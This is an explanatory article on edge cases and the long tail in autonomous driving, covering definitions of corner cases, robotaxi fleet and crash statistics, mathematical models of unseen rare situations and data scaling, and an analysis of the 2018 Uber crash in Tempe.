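# Edge cases and the long tail in autonomous driving, and whether reasoning is harder than perception

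## What is an edge case in automated driving?

Automated driving is the use of sensors and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Its best-known form is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. Robotaxis drive millions of miles a week, and most of those miles involve only routine tasks such as keeping in lane, stopping at red lights and waiting for pedestrians. The difficulties come from edge cases, which are individually rare situations that the software's training covered barely or not at all. People have long disagreed about why edge cases are hard. A car may fail to detect what is around it, or it may detect everything correctly but misjudge what the scene means and what to do.

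### From sensor to brake

In an ordinary driving situation, a robotaxi follows 25 metres behind another car on a city street, both travelling at 50 km/h (about 14 metres per second), when the car ahead starts to brake. In the traditional design, separate pieces of software handle this in four steps, which they repeat many times a second.

The first stage is perception, in which neural networks turn raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds. Here the list includes a car 25 metres ahead in the same lane, slowing with its brake lights on. Prediction then estimates what each road user will do next, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. The car ahead may stop completely, turn into a driveway or speed up again. Planning compares the robotaxi's possible paths for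 collision risk, legality and comfort, and in this case chooses to brake in lane. Control converts that plan into brake pressure and steering angle, and corrects them if the robotaxi slows less than expected. If both cars brake equally hard and the robotaxi starts half a second late, the gap shrinks by 14 m/s × 0.5 s = 7 metres, from 25 to 18. The field no longer regards braking for a slowing car as difficult.

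A car that stops ahead of a robotaxi and stays stopped may be waiting in a queue, or its driver may have parked to unload something. The list of detected objects can look almost the same in both cases, but the robotaxi should wait behind a queued car and go around a parked one. Better sensors would help only if they picked up a further clue, which the software would still have to interpret.

An end-to-end model replaces the four steps with one neural network, which developers train as a whole from sensor input to driving output, often on recordings of human driving. It can take in images of brake lights and output a path that slows the car, though no engineer wrote a rule about brake lights. There may be no object list to inspect afterwards. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that this approach seems to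 produce sophisticated behaviour with less engineering up front. He speculates that once such a model has learned a bad habit, it can be arduous to find the training data that will remove it. The effect on diagnosis is clearer. After an error in a modular system, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian was on the object list. With an end-to-end model, it still makes sense to ask whether the car failed to see or failed to understand, but answering requires an experiment.

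### Who is driving, and where

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 by how the driving is divided between the human and the system. At Level 2, the system both steers and controls speed, while a human driver watches the road constantly and must be ready to take over without warning. A Level 2 system is driver assistance, however capable it is. A Level 3 system drives by itself in limited conditions, and the human may look away but has to take over on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its limits, and if it cannot continue, it has to reach a safe state, usually a stop, without help from anyone in the car. Robotaxis without a driver work at Level 4. A Level 5 system would be able to drive anywhere a person can.

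When a Level 2 car meets an edge case, a good driver can end the episode by braking, perhaps without anyone recording it. In a Level 4 car, nobody on board is responsible for catching the software's mistakes, although the car may be able to ask a remote operator for help. The same software could therefore be acceptable at Level 2 and dangerous at Level 4, and a clean safety record under supervision is weak evidence of how a car will drive unsupervised.

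The operational design domain of a Level 3 or Level 4 system is the set of roads, weather conditions, speeds and times of day in which its makers intend it to drive. The domain can be narrow. The existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams, according to *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025). It can also change quickly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In November it withdrew freeway trips again, this time nationwide, after its cars had driven into closed lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

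Shrinking the operating domain is the crudest way to handle an edge case, and it works when the problem occurs on only one type of road. It helps little with roadworks, police officers or pedestrians who behave oddly, because any domain large enough to be useful contains them.

### Edge cases, corner cases and unfamiliar data

In general engineering, an edge case is a problem that appears when an input reaches an extreme, and a corner case is one that appears when two or more inputs do so together. People who work on automated driving borrowed both terms and used them loosely. The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) found it hard to identify a unified definition. One proposal it describes keeps "edge case" for the boundary of a single parameter and "corner case" for a rare combination of parameters that are each within their normal range. Under the same proposal, something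 new can also be an edge case, as electric scooters were when they first appeared on the streets, even where they were never rare. An earlier review, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), reports a stricter usage in which a combination must be both uncommon and new to count as an edge case. These definitions contradict one another, and many authors treat the two terms as synonyms.

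Machine learning has a more precise concept, the out-of-distribution input. A model learns statistical patterns from a collection of examples, and an input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike those examples. If developers collect data only on sunny days, rain is out-of-distribution in two ways, because it changes both the camera images and how the car responds to its brakes.

Schmidt and colleagues, who work at the Technical University of Munich and BMW, build their definition of a corner case on this. Write *D* for the training data and *P*<sub>D</sub> for its distribution. A new observation *x*, whose correct label is *y*, is a corner case if and only if

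*P*<sub>D</sub>(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0.

They divide such cases into semantic and covariate corner cases. In a semantic corner case, the scene as a whole looks familiar but part of it shows something new, so *P*<sub>D</sub>(*y*) ≈ 0. In a covariate corner case, the labels are familiar (*P*<sub>D</sub>(*y*) > 0) but the input as a whole has changed (*P*<sub>D</sub>(*x*) ≈ 0). Their example is a model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images with no aeroplanes or bad weather. For that model, an aeroplane is a semantic corner case, and a foggy street full of ordinary cars is a covariate one.

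Applying the "≈" in practice requires someone to choose a threshold. A detector computes a familiarity score for each image and compares it with that threshold. The definition still has a useful consequence: a corner case stops being one when developers add examples of it to the training set.

### Three ways to be unfamiliar

Koopman explains the same idea with a picture. Imagine training data as dots on a plane, in two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. (Real data has far more than two dimensions, and he does not claim rigour for the sketch.)

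Point A lies between the clusters. It might be a road that is still damp after rain but has no puddles. Without examples of damp roads, the system may arbitrarily treat the road as fully dry or fully wet. A response in between might be enough, or damp roads might need a lot of data of their own.

Point B lies far from both clusters. It could be a frozen or flooded road, for example. A model may have nothing to extrapolate from here, since it can't learn how deep the water is from examples of dry and wet asphalt.

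Developers usually address both by collecting more data, but they can still miss an outlier even when they collect in exactly the right conditions. Dry roads are sometimes slippery because of spilled oil or sand, and a team could record a great many dry days without encountering one that is. Koopman compares this with buying a million Powerball tickets to learn what the lottery pays. The sample would probably contain no million-dollar prize, though such prizes are the reason people play. Driving has a huge number of these individually unlikely events, and their combined risk is too large to ignore. People in the field call this a long or heavy tail.

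Koopman's remaining type of edge case is a new combination of familiar things, whereas points A and B each involve something unfamiliar. He recalls driving towards a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, with room to drive between them. Any good training set contains people, dogs and roads. He slowed down because something felt wrong, then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he could not see. A car could have located the person and the dog to the centimetre and still have driven into the leash. He makes the same point with a stop sign in a road worker's hand, which calls for different behaviour from a stop sign on a fixed post.

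There are too many combinations of familiar elements to collect examples of them all. A thousand elements form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Most of these combinations have no special meaning for a driver, but nobody has a list of the ones that do.

The definition by Schmidt and colleagues is the most exact available. It covers unfamiliar sights well but does poorly on the cases people have in mind when they say that reasoning is the hard part. Schmidt and colleagues concede that a known object in an unusual place is a corner case only for a model whose recognition depends on location. Their framework handles single images and leaves to future work situations in which the necessary information is absent from the image. Their example is the advice to drive slowly past parked cars because a child might appear. No child is visible, so the reason to slow down has to come from earlier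 moments or from prior knowledge.

### Rare compared with what?

In this field, "rare" means rare in the training data, and human experience is a poor guide to that. Koopman's team examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones and so contained few yellow raincoats or high-visibility vests, which are familiar to any human driver. One published classification lists traffic jams as an anomaly, as Schmidt and colleagues note with some puzzlement, although the Level 3 cars already on sale drive themselves only in jams. Conversely, a scene that would astonish a person is not an edge case for a system whose developers have covered it thoroughly.

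Fleet size also changes what counts as rare. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* cites a definition of a rare situation as one that designers did not document but that happens often enough to trouble a fully deployed fleet. Waymo equates its first 270 million driverless miles with over 300 human lifetimes of driving, or at most 900,000 miles per lifetime, so an average driver may never meet a situation that arises once in a million miles. Hubbard reports, from the regulator's figures, that Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 2.6 million a week. At that rate, they would meet the same situation roughly two or three times a week in that state alone.

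Koopman goes further and holds that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake by an automated car shows by definition that it met an edge case. That seems too strong. It rules out a model erring despite having plenty of relevant examples, and it makes "edge cases cause the failures" true whatever happens. His own article describes a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. If the buses were in the data and the cars still passed them, a shortage of examples cannot be the whole explanation. It is safer to define an edge case as a situation missing from, or under-represented in, the data on which developers trained and tested a driving system, regardless of whether people find it unusual or the car copes with it.

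### Driverless services in December 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. Its two November recalls each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, and it was serving 15 American cities at the end of October, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. California, which publishes the most detailed figures, reported 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. The investment research firm Sacra puts the national total at more than 500,000 trips a week in early November. The company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*.

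Tesla's service is smaller but growing quickly. In mid-November the Texas register listed 1,507 driverless Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), but registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers. Miles are a better measure, and *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that Waymo was driving seven times as many miles per week as Tesla nationally in late October. Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but it did not make clear whether this includes miles under human supervision (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

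The search company Baidu runs Apollo Go in China and also operates it commercially without drivers in Dubai. According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), Apollo Go logged about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter and had a presence in 30 cities by October, including test sites. Amazon's Zoox and the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless cars.

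## Why do rare situations limit reliability?

Even a car that drove perfectly in every familiar situation would sometimes crash. Its crash rate would depend on how often it met something unfamiliar and how often it then did the wrong thing. The usual standard for an acceptable rate is the crash rate of human drivers.

### How rarely people crash

Americans drove 3,294 billion miles in 2024, and police recorded 6.18 million crashes, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. That is one crash every 533,000 miles. An individual car is in a crash more often than that, because many crashes involve two or more vehicles. The National Safety Council (NSC) lists the number of vehicles involved, which allows a fairer comparison.

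| Type of crash (US, 2024) | Crashes | Miles per crash | Vehicles involved | Miles per vehicle involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 36,297 | 91 million | 55,620 | 59 million |
| Injury | 1,676,700 | 2.0 million | 3,074,500 | 1.1 million |
| All police-reported | 6,180,241 | 533,000 | 10,945,000 | 301,000 |

The last row includes the other two. NSC also estimates how many crashes go unreported to the police. With those included, a vehicle crashes about once every 141,000 miles.

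The death rate has fallen since then. NHTSA (2026) puts it at 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026, or one death every 98 million miles. These averages include drunk drivers, and 30% of the people who died on American roads in 2024 died in crashes that involved an alcohol-impaired driver. A sober, attentive person drives more safely than the average, so matching the average is a modest goal for an autonomous car.

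It still means driving about 300,000 miles between police-reported crashes and 59 million miles between fatal ones. (Proving that a car has reached such a rate takes many more miles.)

### Fifty thousand rare situations

Suppose there are 50,000 kinds of rare situation, and a car meets each of them once in 10 million miles on average. Most people would never meet a given kind in a lifetime of driving, but the car would meet a rare situation of some kind 50,000 times in 10 million miles, or once every 200 miles.

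If the developers now collect 10 million miles of data, each kind should appear once on average, but some will appear three times and others not at all. If the encounters are independent, the number of appearances follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability that a given kind has not appeared is e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37%. Roughly 18,400 of the 50,000 kinds are still missing from the data, and the car will meet one of them every 10,000,000 / 18,400 ≈ 540 miles on average. The combined probability of everything that has not yet appeared is called the unseen mass.

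Most encounters with an unseen situation end harmlessly. If the car made no mistakes in other situations, it could have a police-reported crash in one of every 550 or so unseen encounters and still match the average driver's crash rate. For fatal crashes, the limit would be about one in 109,000. Developers can make the car safer by collecting more data, so that fewer kinds of situations are unseen, or by building a car that handles unseen situations better.

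Estimating how much is missing doesn't require the full list. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found that the chance of the next observation being a new kind is roughly the share of observations so far that are the only one of their kind. In the example, 10 million miles contain about 50,000 rare encounters, and about 18,400 kinds appear exactly once. Dividing gives 37%, which matches the true value. The estimate depends on which encounters count as the same kind, and that is hard to decide. A child running out from behind a van could be one kind of situation, or dozens if darkness, rain and the child's speed each change what the car should do.

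For the same reason, the claim that driving contains "tens of thousands" of rare situations is an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a count. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used a larger number, 100,000, but only as an assumption for a worked example, and the 50,000 used here has no better basis.

### Koopman's ceiling

If all rare situations were equally rare, more driving would soon deal with them. After 50 million miles, the car would not yet have seen about 340 of the 50,000 kinds, and it would meet one of those every 30,000 miles. After 100 million miles, only about two kinds would remain unseen, and the car would meet one of them every 4.4 million miles. Waymo has driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. In this simple model, it would have seen each kind about 27 times and almost certainly missed none.

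Koopman, however, writes that companies have spent a few tens of billions of dollars and realised that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. In a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop, he showed how this could happen by comparing two imaginary worlds with equal odds of a dangerous surprise. In both, a car meets one every million miles. Its developers test it for a billion miles, about 25 round trips on every road in the world, and fix every problem they find.

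Suppose a car meets a surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once in 100 million miles, the developers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each arising once in 100 billion miles, they see only about 1% of them. Fixing that 1% raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

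The failure rate at the start of testing can be the same whether a system's failures come from a short list of situations or a long one. Developers can tell which it is by checking how often the same failures recur, since few will repeat if the list is long.

Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail ceiling. In his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concludes that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never make a car safe enough, and that the car will also need a way to notice when something is new to it. He was careful not to state as fact that the real world is heavy-tailed, and put a question mark after the phrase on his slide.

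### When some situations are much rarer than others

Some rare situations are much more likely than others, so assuming equal odds is unrealistic. *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a set of slides by Waymo engineer Vanhoucke, lists last-minute lane changes, flooding and a barbecue grill falling off a truck as examples of the long tail. A last-minute lane change must be thousands of times as common as a falling grill.

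The standard way to describe such a spread is Zipf's law, which the linguist George Zipf made famous with counts of words. Rank the kinds of situation from most to least common, so that *i* = 1 is the commonest. The probability that an encounter is of kind *i* is then

*p*<sub>i</sub> = *i*<sup>−b</sup> / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent *b* has to be greater than 1 if the list is endless. The closer it is to 1, the heavier the tail.

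After *T* encounters, kind *i* should have appeared about *p*<sub>i</sub>*T* times. If that number is well above 1, the kind has almost certainly appeared, and if it is well below 1, it almost certainly hasn't. The boundary lies near the rank where *p*<sub>i</sub> = 1/*T*. Since *p*<sub>i</sub> is proportional to *i*<sup>−b</sup>, that rank grows as *T*<sup>1/b</sup>. The unseen mass is the sum of all the probabilities beyond the boundary. For a Zipf law, the sum beyond rank *i* is proportional to *i*<sup>1−b</sup>, and putting in *i* = *T*<sup>1/b</sup> gives

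unseen mass ∝ *T*<sup>−(b−1)/b</sup>.

With *b* = 1.25, the exponent is −0.2. Driving ten times as many miles multiplies the unseen mass by 10<sup>−0.2</sup> = 0.63, a reduction of only about 37%. Halving the unseen mass takes 32 times as many miles, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many.

Suppose, as before, that a car meets an unseen situation every 540 miles after 10 million miles of data, and its developers then extend the data to 100 million miles. The distance between unseen situations rises to 4.4 million miles if all situations are equally likely, but only to about 860 miles if their frequencies follow Zipf's law.

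The value of *b* for driving is unknown, and 1.25 is only an illustration. The formula also treats the list of situations as endless. With a finite list, the unseen mass would eventually start to fall quickly, as it does with equal odds, although new things such as electric scooters keep adding to the list.

### The march of nines

Engineers often express reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. In the October 2025 podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy, who had worked on self-driving at Tesla for five years, why it had taken so long. Karpathy recalled a perfect ride with Waymo around Palo Alto in about 2014, when he thought the technology was very close. He called what followed a "march of nines". He said a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine,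 and each further nine takes as much work as the last. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines during his five years there.

The number of nines of reliability depends on the unit. Per mile, an average American driver has more than five nines (99.999%) for avoiding police-reported crashes and almost eight for avoiding fatal ones.

Karpathy's rule holds exactly when all situations are equally likely. In the example with 50,000 kinds of situation, every additional 23 million miles cuts the unseen mass to a tenth, so each nine takes the same number of miles. Under the Zipf distribution with *b* = 1.25, each nine requires 100,000 times as much data as before, and no fleet can achieve that kind of growth more than once or twice. If the world is heavy-tailed and Karpathy is still right about the effort, most of it must go into something other than collecting miles, such as better models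 or better-chosen data. However, his rule is one engineer's impression, and he did not offer measurements.

### Why one look may not be enough

A situation counts as solved in these calculations once it has appeared in the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, argue that a neural network needs many examples of a rare situation, and more examples the rarer it is. Both work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

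The argument concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training neural networks. SGD measures the network's error on one example, or a small batch, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this with the next example or batch, millions or billions of times.

Driving examples often have more than one right answer. A driver behind a slow cyclist may overtake now or wait a few seconds, and both can be safe, but the recording contains only what that driver did. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua build a toy problem with this property. Nine in ten examples are of a single common type with two correct labels, and the network is given one of the two at random, with equal probability. The remaining tenth are many rare examples, each with one fixed label, whose frequencies follow a Zipf law.

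To get a particular rare example right, the network has to learn the size of its weights along one direction in *d*-dimensional space. Each time the example appears, SGD pushes this number the right way. The example makes up a fraction *p*<sub>i</sub> of the data, so after *T* steps these pushes add up to a signal of about *p*<sub>i</sub>*T*.

The common examples push on the same number. Because of the coin toss, they push it up as often as down, but the pushes don't cancel exactly. Like a person who takes each step forwards or backwards at random, the number drifts away from its starting point by an amount that grows as √*T*. Only about 1/√*d* of each push lies along the direction in question, so the noise is about √(*T*/*d*). The ratio of signal to noise is

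*p*<sub>i</sub>*T* / √(*T*/*d*) = *p*<sub>i</sub>√(*Td*).

For the network to learn the example reliably, the ratio has to be at least about 1, and therefore

*T* ≥ 1 / (*d* *p*<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>), up to a constant.

Take *d* = 1,000 and a situation that makes up one example in a million. The network needs a billion examples, among which the situation appears 1,000 times. A situation ten times as rare needs 100 billion examples and 10,000 appearances. (The extra cost applies only to situations rarer than about 1/*d*. For anything more common, the formula asks for less than one appearance.)

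The boundary between what the network has and hasn't learned is now where *p*<sub>i</sub> is about 1/√*T*, instead of 1/*T*. This halves the exponent, so the remaining error falls as *T*<sup>−(b−1)/(2b)</sup>.

| Tail exponent *b* | Error removed by ten times the data, if one appearance is enough | Error removed by ten times the data, with the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 54% | 32% |
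| 1.25 | 37% | 21% |
| 1.1 | 19% | 10% |

In the companion post *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) calculate that, with an exponent of 0.1, developers would need about 10<sup>40</sup> times as much data to reduce the error from one in a hundred to one in a million. They present this as a reason to search for failures deliberately and train on those, and they describe a Mobileye tool that does so. Mobileye has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but that is no reason to ignore the mathematics.

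### Testing the argument

The toy problem leaves out generalisation. Its rare examples can have any labels, and the appendix suggests choosing each one independently at random. Learning a million of them then doesn't help a network predict the next. This is a standard way to show the worst case, but real situations have more in common with each other. A car that has learned to steer around a mattress has probably learned something about sofas, but much less about the invisible leash between a dog and its owner.

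Koopman's ceiling and the calculation of unseen mass share this assumption. In Koopman's model, developers fix one surprise at a time, and no fix helps with any other. In his harder world, they find about 1,000 of the 100,000 surprises. If each fix also dealt with 99 related surprises, they could in principle deal with nearly all of them. All three arguments show that a learner that memorises can't become safe by driving more, but they provide little evidence about one that generalises well.

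The random drift described by the noise term must also belong to a stage of training before the units specialise, and the post does not work out how long that stage lasts. In the network that the appendix constructs to solve the toy problem, the units that deal with rare examples switch off completely when a common example comes in. SGD does not change the incoming weights of a unit that is off, so once units have specialised in this way, common examples can no longer disturb what they have learned about rare ones. The companion post calls the result rigorous, which seems too strong. It also includes an unproven conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse.

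Both posts also cite the "Chinchilla law" for language models as evidence for the theory. According to both, the law shows that error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent below 0.1, and the companion post notes that *b* = 1.25 gives exactly 0.1. The Chinchilla figure is wrong, because Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published the law in 2022, fitted exponents of about 0.28 for data and 0.34 for model size. Exponents just under 0.1 come from a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI.

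With an exponent of 0.1, a hundredfold reduction in error takes 10<sup>20</sup> times as much data. With 0.28, it takes about 14 million times as much, which is still out of reach for a company that already has millions of miles. The practical conclusion therefore holds even though the claimed match fails. The formula (*b* − 1)/(2*b*) can produce any exponent between 0 and 0.5, and a value of *b* near 2.3 would have fitted 0.28 just as well. Until somebody measures *b* for driving, agreement with an observed exponent is not evidence for the theory. Language loss is also a different quantity from the rate at which a car makes dangerous mistakes.

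The companion post argues more simply that training does little to correct rare failures because it minimises the average error over all examples. Suppose that a car always fails when a motorcyclist has fallen and is lying in the road, and that this happens in one scene in 10 million. The failure adds almost nothing to the average error, so training does almost nothing to correct it. The car's average distance between failures may also look excellent. Yet the failure is completely predictable and will endanger every fallen rider the car encounters.

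### What happens when developers add data

Experiments show that driving models improve steadily with scale. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports on a family of models trained on about 500,000 hours of driving. The models forecast how road users will move and plan the car's own path at the same time. Their performance improved as a power law in total computation, as it does for language models, and models with a lower training loss also did better on the evaluation metrics. At 20 to 30 miles per hour, 500,000 hours is 10 to 15 million miles, about as much data as in the example with 50,000 situations.

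Extra computation while the car is driving can also help. The researchers had smaller models generate many possible futures and grouped similar ones together. This made the smaller models competitive with larger ones, but beyond a certain amount of computation, a larger model made better use of it. Vanhoucke sums up the work on scale by saying that performance grows with model size and data once the architecture is good.

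The pessimists also predict a power law, so none of this contradicts them. They disagree with the optimists about how steep it is in the tail. Average performance in ordinary driving can improve for years while the case of the fallen motorcyclist remains unsolved.

The kind of data developers add seems to matter more than the amount. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios worked better than adding randomly chosen ones. The signal-to-noise formula predicts this. If developers make a situation ten times as common in the training data, the network needs only a hundredth as many steps to learn it. Almost any other theory of learning would also predict an improvement, though perhaps a smaller one.

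In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided their data into domains and fitted a separate scaling law to each, to estimate how much adding data from that domain would improve the model's scores. They then repeatedly added data from the domain with the largest predicted gain. On a combined score for obeying driving rules, their end-to-end model beat the alternatives with up to 80% less data. If domains differ this much in what they contribute, no single exponent can describe how performance scales with driving data, and forecasts that extend one curve by twenty or forty orders of magnitude deserve little trust.

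*OpenLongTail* (2026) also provides some evidence on generalisation. It presents a system that converts ordinary single-camera videos into the synchronised multi-camera scenes that driving models train on. Models trained with these scenes handled rare events better and recovered from some earlier failures, even though the videos came from outside their usual data. The tests used simulations in which the model's outputs move the car and so change what it sees next. The benefit depended on how closely the videos matched the rare events in the test, which suggests that what a model learns from one situation helps in similar ones, but helps less as the similarity decreases. However, part of the gain may come from seeing the same kinds of event filmed elsewhere, which could help even a model that only memorises.

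Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and into giving the car enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic down the road. In his view, large models trained on text and images now have these abilities, so developers would no longer need an example of every case. Karpathy agreed that these models generalise more broadly, but said that they still had many gaps and that he didn't know how much came "for free".

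## Why is reasoning said to be harder than perception?

Many people in the field believe that developers have largely solved perception, and that a lack of the common sense Patel mentioned now limits how well cars cope with rare situations. They usually call this common sense "reasoning", by which they mean inferring what a scene means, and what to do, from context, rules and other people's likely aims.

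1. Neural networks trained on large sets of labelled data now find and locate common road users reliably.
2. In many of the situations that still cause trouble, the car recognises every object, but the right response depends on how the objects relate to one another.
3. There are too many such relations for developers to collect examples of each.
4. People handle them with general knowledge, such as what a road worker's job is or how a leash behaves. They did not learn this by driving, and recordings of driving contain little of it.
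5. Better sensors and more miles will therefore not be enough. The car also needs this knowledge and a way of applying it to scenes it has never met.

The claim that the car usually recognises every object is the most open to doubt. Developers rarely publish their failures sorted by cause, so the best public evidence comes from accident investigations and simulations.

### Who makes the argument

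Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project before it became Waymo, gave a well-known example in a 2015 TED talk. One of the project's cars came upon a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on the road, which Urmson noted no driving handbook covers. The car slowed down and drove safely without identifying what she was doing. Being careful around anything that moves erratically is often enough to handle a scene safely, even if the car can't interpret it.

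Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, was more worried about everyday interactions between drivers and pedestrians. In 2017 he described how people in his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, use glances and small movements to settle who goes first, much as drivers do at a four-way stop. Caution works less well in these situations, because a car that always gives way may never get through.

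Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew in February 2026 that edge cases involving human behaviour are trickier than perceptual ones, such as someone walking down the street with a disco ball. All systems struggle with such sights to some extent, he said, but general-purpose vision algorithms "do a pretty good job". He thinks trying to collect every case doesn't work because new ones keep arriving, whereas a 16-year-old with six hours of driver's education can reason through situations they have never seen.

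Sixteen-year-olds also crash far more often per mile than experienced adults, so this ability alone does not make someone a safe driver. But they have spent 16 years learning how people and objects behave, almost none of it behind the wheel, which supports Olson's point about where that knowledge comes from.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) make the claim most bluntly in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, writing that decision-making in the long tail, "not perception, has long been the bottleneck". The group, based mainly in Karlsruhe, credits public datasets and benchmarks with much of the progress in perception, and points out that Waymo's cars now work in many regions. But they start from this claim and don't test it, since their experiment is about whether models act on the reasons they state. They also have an interest in the claim, because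 they are presenting a dataset for testing reasoning, and so does Olson, who runs a company that is relying on reasoning.

### Two stop signs

The clearest illustration is Koopman's comparison of a hand-held stop sign with a fixed one. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. In the other, a road worker holds a stop sign on a movable pole. The car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to its "slow" side.

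A car that mistook the worker's sign for an ordinary one would pause and then drive into the roadworks, perhaps towards oncoming traffic. If it mistook an ordinary sign for a worker's, it would wait indefinitely at the junction for the sign to turn.

The car has to judge whether the pole is fixed in the ground, and Koopman lists several clues. The worker is probably wearing high-visibility clothing. The roadworks may be in view or round a corner. The foot of a movable pole may stand on the road surface, where nobody would install a permanent sign. A detailed map would help, but maps contain mistakes and some cars don't have one. No single clue is decisive, so the car has to weigh them together. The same problem arises near schools, where a guard's stop paddle means "stay stopped" only when it is held out, and where a child might be wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it.

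However, nearly every clue on this list is visible. Developers could collect thousands of pictures of hand-held stop signs, label them as a separate class and train a detector to distinguish them from fixed signs. The car would then need only perception and a simple rule to handle this case. But the new class would not cover variations such as a worker who waves the car through while the sign still reads "stop".

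### Uber in Tempe, 2018

If the argument is right, even accidents that look like perception failures should involve misjudgement. Investigators can check this because the cars record what they detect.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The test driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found no record of a sensor failure in the car's data. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, and the system tracked her from then on but kept changing its classification of her.

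| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
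| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Herzberg was walking across the road, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian because its designers had not provided for people who cross outside crosswalks.

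By the time the software placed her in the car's path, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then waited one second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent needless emergency stops. Uber had also decided that the car should not brake hard merely to soften a collision it could not avoid. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the driver grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the impact.

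Even a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have been early enough for the car to stop. The car was then about 50 metres away, and stopping from 44.6 mph takes about 42 metres within Uber's own limits (braking at up to 7 m/s², built up at no more than 5 m/s² per second).

The software would probably have made that prediction if it had consistently labeled her a pedestrian, because it could then have used her speed to predict that she would cross. Keeping her earlier positions would probably have worked too, because the software could have used them to detect that something was moving across the road, whatever the label. The first change would improve perception and the second would improve prediction, so the failure can't be attributed to only one of them. Uber later changed the software to keep the positions. The company told the NTSB that its revised system would have identified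 Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

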